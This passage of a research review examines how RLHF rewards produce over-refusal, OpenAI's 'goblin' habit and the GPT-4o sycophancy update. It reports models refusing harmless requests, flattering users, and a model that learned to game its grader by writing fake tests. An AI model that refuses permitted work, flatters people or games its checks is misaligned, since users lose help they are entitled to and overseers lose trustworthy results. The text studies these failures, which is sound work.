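As a rough illustration, suppose the model starts with a 1% chance of refusing any request, and training raises the log-odds of refusing harmful requests by 7. It now has a 92% chance of refusing those. For a harmless request with half as much overlap, the log-odds rise by 3.5 and the chance of refusal reaches 25%. With a tenth as much overlap, they rise by 0.7 and the chance reaches 2%.

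Lu and colleagues measured the overlap using 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. They approximated the calculation and considered only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The harmful requests overlapped strongly with the harmless lookalikes, and the overlap stayed about the same throughout fine-tuning. The model therefore learned to refuse without getting better at telling these two kinds of request apart.

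Their remedy adds a stage before safety training that separates the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request. It reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, which supports the explanation. The result on one of their five over-refusal benchmarks is weak evidence, though, because the extra stage trained the model on the same 250 XSTest prompts that the benchmark uses.

One would expect the problem to go away if the training data also included lookalike requests with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why models may still refuse harmless requests when all the labels are correct. They consider the margin by which the model prefers a refusal to the correct helpful answer:

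$$m=\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x')-\log p(\text{helpful answer}\mid x')$$

Let **g**ᵣ and **g**ₕ be the gradients of these two log-probabilities, and let **u** be the direction in which the harmful examples push the parameters. One small step changes the margin by about η(**g**ᵣ − **g**ₕ)·**u**. The harmful examples therefore push the model towards refusing *x*′ whenever **u** has a larger dot product with **g**ᵣ than with **g**ₕ. Chen and colleagues found this in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

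They also found that gradients from different harmful examples resemble one another, so they add up along a few shared directions. Gradients from harmless lookalikes are more varied and reinforce each other less. Correctly labelled lookalikes train the model to answer harmless requests, but the combined effect of the harmful examples can outweigh them and leave the model more likely to refuse.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes were easy to tell apart at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. Meta had already given the model safety training, so some of this overlap may be a result of that training and not a cause of over-refusal. Chen and colleagues' method removes the shared refusal directions from the lookalikes' gradients and trains the model to keep the two groups' representations apart. It beat the next-best method on over-refusal by up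 to a relative 14%.

The same spread should occur under PPO and GRPO, since they also make a refusal more likely by following its gradient. But reinforcement learning can correct it, because when the policy starts to refuse safe requests, those refusals appear among its own samples and the judge can give them lower scores. A judge that scores them almost as highly as helpful answers provides hardly any correction, which would explain why OpenAI's first run went so badly. Reward models also learn by gradient descent, so a high score for refusing harmful requests may spread to refusals of safe requests that look similar, though none of these studies tested that.

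### Is RLHF wrongly blamed?

In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that the method got a bad reputation because of decisions developers made. In the best-known example, a user asked Llama 2's chatbot how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), and it refused to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert attributes this refusal, which people usually blame on RLHF, mostly to an overly cautious period when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with RLHF. Lambert adds that the problem faded very quickly.

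The OpenAI experiments support Lambert's defence of the algorithm. PPO produced one policy that refused every safe request and another that refused 3%, depending on the reward and the examples used before PPO. But this defence doesn't extend to the reward models. If RLHF reliably produces whatever behaviour is rewarded, a reward model that scores refusals too highly will reliably lead to refusals. Lambert seems to accept this, because the same lecture lists over-refusal among the signs of an over-optimised model.

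Lambert's point about developers' choices also fits the Linux case, which nobody has traced to a particular part of Llama 2's training. Meta used supervised fine-tuning on safe replies, context distillation and a safety reward model, and any of them could have taught the chatbot to refuse questions containing the word "kill". Meta reported only that the chatbot sometimes misjudged prompts with words common in unsafe text, such as "bomb".

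### How common over-refusal is now

Two public benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmless prompts. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts written by hand, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", along with matching unsafe ones. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) is a collection of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe instructions.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) ran both on 21 open-weight models and used other language models to classify the answers. Refusal rates on OR-Bench's harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. The table shows five of the models and how often each gave unsafe content in response to harmful prompts.

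| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had a correlation of −0.03 with the rate of complying with harmful ones, so neither rate is of practically any use for predicting the other. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and Airavata did badly on both. Across different models, greater safety therefore doesn't necessarily come with more over-refusal. There can still be a trade-off within a single training setup, and Mu and colleagues found a clear one when they varied the ratio of harmful to safe prompts.

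Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the benchmark. Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only 4.2% on XSTest, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4% on XSTest. OpenAI's policy trained on human ratings refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts in that study and about 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation, which combined XSTest prompts with real ones. A model that does well on XSTest may still refuse many reasonable requests that resemble harmful ones in ways XSTest doesn't cover.

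Models refused some harmless prompts just because they mentioned a group of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people. When one user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't give a response that might seem discriminatory.

The audit only partly supports Lambert's claim that the problem faded quickly. Several models hardly ever refused harmless prompts. But in the Llama family, the rate of such refusals on ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, rose from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models the paper names all have open weights and date from early 2025 or earlier, so its results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

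Al Hasan and Biswas note that models from the same family behaved alike across sizes and generations. They suggest that training after pretraining matters more than architecture or size. Either a biased reward or a biased set of examples could explain this pattern, and the audit can't show which one does.

### Scoring the reasoning separately from the answer

Reasoning models could in principle consider whether a request is harmful before deciding whether to answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) found that current open models rarely do this in a useful way. The models either avoided any harmful interpretation in their reasoning, or explored one and then tended to give a harmful final answer too.

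One proposed remedy rewards the reasoning and the final answer separately. On harmful prompts, the reasoning gets a higher reward for considering harmful interpretations, up to a limit, and the answer gets a higher reward for being safe. On harmless prompts, a single reward measures helpfulness. The idea is that a model can better recognize when a harmless interpretation of an ambiguous request fits if it has also examined the harmful one.

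They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with versions trained under simpler rewards. All versions used the same starting model, prompts and reward models. Safety is the share of attacks the model resisted, and compliance is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered, averaged over XSTest and two other sets. The table gives the quadratic mean of the two.

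| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safety of the answer only | 0.892 |
| Safety of the answer plus harmful exploration, as one sum | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |

An earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. It is hard to tell from the combined score how much over-refusal itself fell, and a quadratic mean favours uneven results. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, slightly more than one with 90% on both. The harmonic mean, which Mu and colleagues used, would rank the balanced model higher, at 0.90 against 0.89.

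Training on the sum of the two rewards soon made the answers about as safe as they could get, but the reward for harmful exploration continued to rise. The policy's reasoning became more harmful than it needed to be, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately largely prevented this, because reasoning tokens no longer received credit for a safe answer and answer tokens no longer received credit for harmful reasoning.

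In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that a single safety score for a whole response encourages reward hacking. They use four scores instead, including one for useful advice in the final answer, so a bare refusal no longer gets the maximum reward, even when the request is harmful. This addresses the weakness in Anthropic's early ratings, which did not reward a policy for doing better than "I can't answer that". They report much lower over-refusal in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

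## Two reward errors that reached ChatGPT users

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained for experiments, but OpenAI has traced two faults in ChatGPT at least partly to a reward: a habit of mentioning goblins and a few days of excessive flattery. The goblin case also shows how a habit can spread to conversations where the reward never applied.

### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

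ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds instructions before the conversation. The instructions for "Nerdy" described an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models with a reward for answers that suited this personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this reward was unintentionally higher for answers with metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

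OpenAI first saw the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4, so the company looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

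This doesn't show that the reward caused the odd metaphors. A model told to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness will probably produce them anyway, and OpenAI says the instructions partly explain the habit.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out for favouring the creature words, scoring answers that contained them higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

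Comparing answers to the same task keeps differences between tasks from looking like a reward for goblins. Suppose fantasy stories score 2 points on average and tax advice scores 1, and goblins appear only in the stories. Across all answers, goblins would seem to earn an extra point even if they had no effect on the reward. That apparent bonus disappears among answers to a single task, and any difference in reward that remains is the kind that changes a policy.

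OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the score differences were. A share of 76.2% would fit 16 datasets out of 21, among other totals. If creature words had no effect on the score, at least 16 out of 21 datasets would favour them only about 1.3% of the time. Searching through several rewards makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance, but this one belonged to the personality that the usage figures had already pointed to.

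The audit doesn't show why these answers scored higher. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have responded to the overall style rather than the word. Replacing the goblin with a plain word and scoring the answer again would separate the two explanations. Leng and colleagues used a similar method when they changed only an answer's confidence rating. The policy learns to mention goblins in either case, but the right repair depends on the explanation. If style earned the reward, a penalty on two words wouldn't discourage mentions of other creatures, and OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among its models' verbal tics.

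A judge that scores one answer at a time also can't detect this fault, because the problem is the repetition of goblin metaphors across thousands of conversations. A single one may be charming and deserve a good score.

### Why the habit spread beyond its prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

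Even when goblin mentions rise by the same factor everywhere, most still occur under the Nerdy personality. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% of other answers. Both rates quadrupled, so the log probability of a mention increased equally in both cases. In the gradient formula for refusals, this means that an update on a Nerdy prompt had almost its full effect on other prompts.

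Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple model of how this could happen. They treat a language model as a mixture of several policies:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

Each policy π*ᵢ* may behave differently on different prompts, but its weight *wᵢ* is the same for every prompt. When training raises the weights of the policies that score best on the training prompts, their behaviour on all other prompts gains weight too.

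Suppose the model is a mixture of policies, and only one of them, a whimsical policy with a weight of 0.1, mentions goblins. It does so in 10% of its answers under the Nerdy instructions and 0.1% of its answers elsewhere, so the whole model mentions goblins in 1% and 0.01% of answers. If the Nerdy reward raises the policy's weight to 0.4, those rates become 4% and 0.04%. Both rise fourfold, and OpenAI also saw the two rates rise by the same proportion. Nobody has tested whether this happened inside ChatGPT.

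Barzdukas and colleagues showed that the mechanism can operate in a real model. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused otherwise identical questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B. Because the researchers built this model to fail, the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

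### Model answers as training data

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT examples and found many that contained the two words.

The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the habit more common, some of the model's answers become SFT examples, and the next round of training makes the habit stronger. Reusing answers this way strengthens the habit if the selection favours it. A model that imitates a random sample of its own answers should keep roughly the same rate. Suppose 1% of answers mention goblins, and developers are three times as likely to keep those answers as any others. Goblins then appear in 2.9% of the SFT examples. If each new model matches its examples, the share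 rises to 8.3% after a second round and 21% after a third.

It isn't clear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from this loop. OpenAI began training the model before it had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have reinforced the habit directly. The table separates what the company measured from what it inferred.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words became more common | Word counts in ChatGPT responses | Measured |
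| The Nerdy personality produced most of them | 66.7% of goblin mentions in 2.5% of responses | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favoured answers with them | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | Measured, as a correlation |
| That reward made the model use them more | Mentions rose during training | Inferred |
| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other prompts | Mentions rose in near proportion without the instructions | Rise measured, cause inferred |
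| Reused answers passed the habit to GPT-5.5 | Many SFT examples contained the words | Presence measured, effect inferred |

The inferences are plausible, but the run's other rewards and data could have raised mentions of creatures both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would test that, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. The company removed the Nerdy reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it also added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

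### The GPT-4o update

A more serious fault had reached users a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

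OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a routine part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, disclosed that the update had added a new reward signal based on those ratings. Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" but, in a blog note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

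The ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the update had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

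Testing each change separately could miss the problem. Suppose the existing rewards score a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of two changes narrows the gap by 0.3 points. Either change alone leaves the flattering answer 0.2 points behind, but both together put it 0.1 points ahead. At β = 0.2, the penalised optimum multiplies the starting odds of flattery by 0.37 with one change and by 1.65 with both, so adding the second change makes training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it.

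OpenAI had also tested the combined model before release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
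| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |

The user trial examined the trained model's own answers, as a test for relocated bias should. However, such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, and the update had used the same kind of rating as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well on this test. The staff who felt that something was wrong were using a different standard, and OpenAI overruled them because the trial users had responded well.

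Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In its first account, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. Nerdy later became one of the personalities on offer, though OpenAI doesn't link the two episodes.

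The evidence that the new reward caused the flattery is weaker than the evidence in the goblin case. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no scores showing that the ratings favoured flattering answers. Restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so the recovery doesn't show whether the ratings or another change caused the flattery.

GPT-4o also had a history of sycophancy, which OpenAI staff had been discussing for some time. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 open training histories and found that sycophancy was usually present before SFT or reinforcement learning began, which is another reason not to assume that one reward created the problem. Later training made sycophancy stronger in some models and weaker in others.

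That later training did largely determine which questions a model gave in to users on. Models built from the same base could have similar average sycophancy but give in on different questions. A single sycophancy score in a release test could therefore miss a change that matters to users.

### Generalisation in controlled experiments

In the goblin case, RLHF in one sense generalised too well, because the policy's habit spread to settings where nobody wanted it. Most experiments on generalisation instead test whether a skill carries over to new inputs.

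*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, then tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4 compared each summary to a human one. PPO beat SFT on both kinds of text. All the methods did worse on news by similar amounts, so PPO's advantage there mostly reflected better summaries in general.

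PPO's advantage in following instructions depended on how unfamiliar the test was. Both methods lost about the same amount of quality on a moderately different set of instructions, but PPO did much better on requests with several dependent steps. The reward model for summaries also lost little accuracy when the subject changed, matching human choices on 71.6% of news comparisons and 75.8% of Reddit ones. These results therefore don't show what happens when a reward model fails on new inputs.

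Kirk and colleagues also measured variety in the summaries. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, then compared summaries within each post and across posts. PPO greatly reduced variety within a post, by measures of both wording and meaning. A measure of whether sentences contradicted or implied one another did not clearly change.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This is closer to the goblin problem, in which the same metaphor appears in answers to unrelated questions. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model without reducing this kind of variety on the first two measures, so the reward model can't be the whole explanation. A larger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety among summaries of the same post, even though it is meant to keep the policy close to the more varied SFT model. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language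 Models* similarly separates variety in a model's token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

Later studies disagree on how much of the advantage on new inputs comes from reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that SFT overfitted its training data even when the examples were more varied. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of that effect to using the same prompt wording throughout training. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that SFT first improved performance on unfamiliar problems and then reduced it, and that reinforcement learning mainly restored what was lost during later SFT.

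The amount of training data also affects how well a model generalises. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem. When SFT used about 138,000 answers to match that total, it generalised about as well, and SFT on a mixture of answers from two models did better still. Kirk and colleagues didn't match the amount of data in this way. But Hou, Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, so their results may not apply to a reward model built from human preferences.

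### How far a trained habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, directly tested how habits spread, with goblins as one example. They fine-tuned small models on answers that all contained the word "goblin", under various standing instructions, one of which was the opening sentence of the Nerdy instructions. The table gives the share of answers mentioning goblins, apparently averaged over three personas.

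| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | With the persona's instructions | With other instructions or none |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona's instructions | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no instructions | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no instructions, then with the persona's | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A model trained under a distinctive persona showed the habit almost only under that persona, unless it had already learned the habit without instructions. Across four habits and 15 sets of instructions, a habit tended to spread less when the instructions moved the model's internal state further from its default. The average correlation between that distance and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

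The first row and OpenAI's finding use different measures, which may explain why they seem to conflict. OpenAI reported relative rises, and 0.4% could be a large relative rise for a word that rarely appeared before. The training methods also differed, since the goblin experiment used SFT and OpenAI applied its reward during reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning. They trained a model on programming problems, with instructions to act as an expert programmer and a grader that would accept a fake test written by the model itself. The model never cheated before training, but afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of its answers with those instructions, 41.8% with no instructions and 53.6% with instructions that forbade cheating.

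They then added a KL penalty on the answers the model gave without any instructions, which cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every set of instructions they tested. Coding accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but seemed to lose much of the accuracy gain, though that difference is uncertain with only three runs per method. The new penalty might have contained a habit like the goblins, but nobody has tested it with a personality reward.

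The spread of rewarded behaviour to new situations can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in a small share of its training conversations. It did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model trained with the same amount of computing but without those conversations. Rewarding the traits only in conversations about health also improved behaviour on other subjects.

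### What company accounts can establish

OpenAI can see the rewards, training data and intermediate answers of its own models, so its accounts contain evidence that outsiders couldn't gather. In them, the company also admits mistakes it had reason to play down, which makes the basic story more credible. Outsiders can check parts of the story, as Folkestad did by finding the instruction about goblins and pigeons in Codex's open-source code. His post is listed in the link collection *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*.

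But outsiders can't score the same answers with the Nerdy reward, inspect the datasets behind the 76.2%, or retrain GPT-4o without the user ratings. They have to trust OpenAI's measurements, and they can't rule out causes that OpenAI didn't examine. OpenAI's published experiments on refusals give stronger evidence because Mu and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the SFT data and prompts the same. Neither ChatGPT account includes such a comparison. We also can't learn from these accounts how often reward errors reach users, since a company can describe only the errors it notices.
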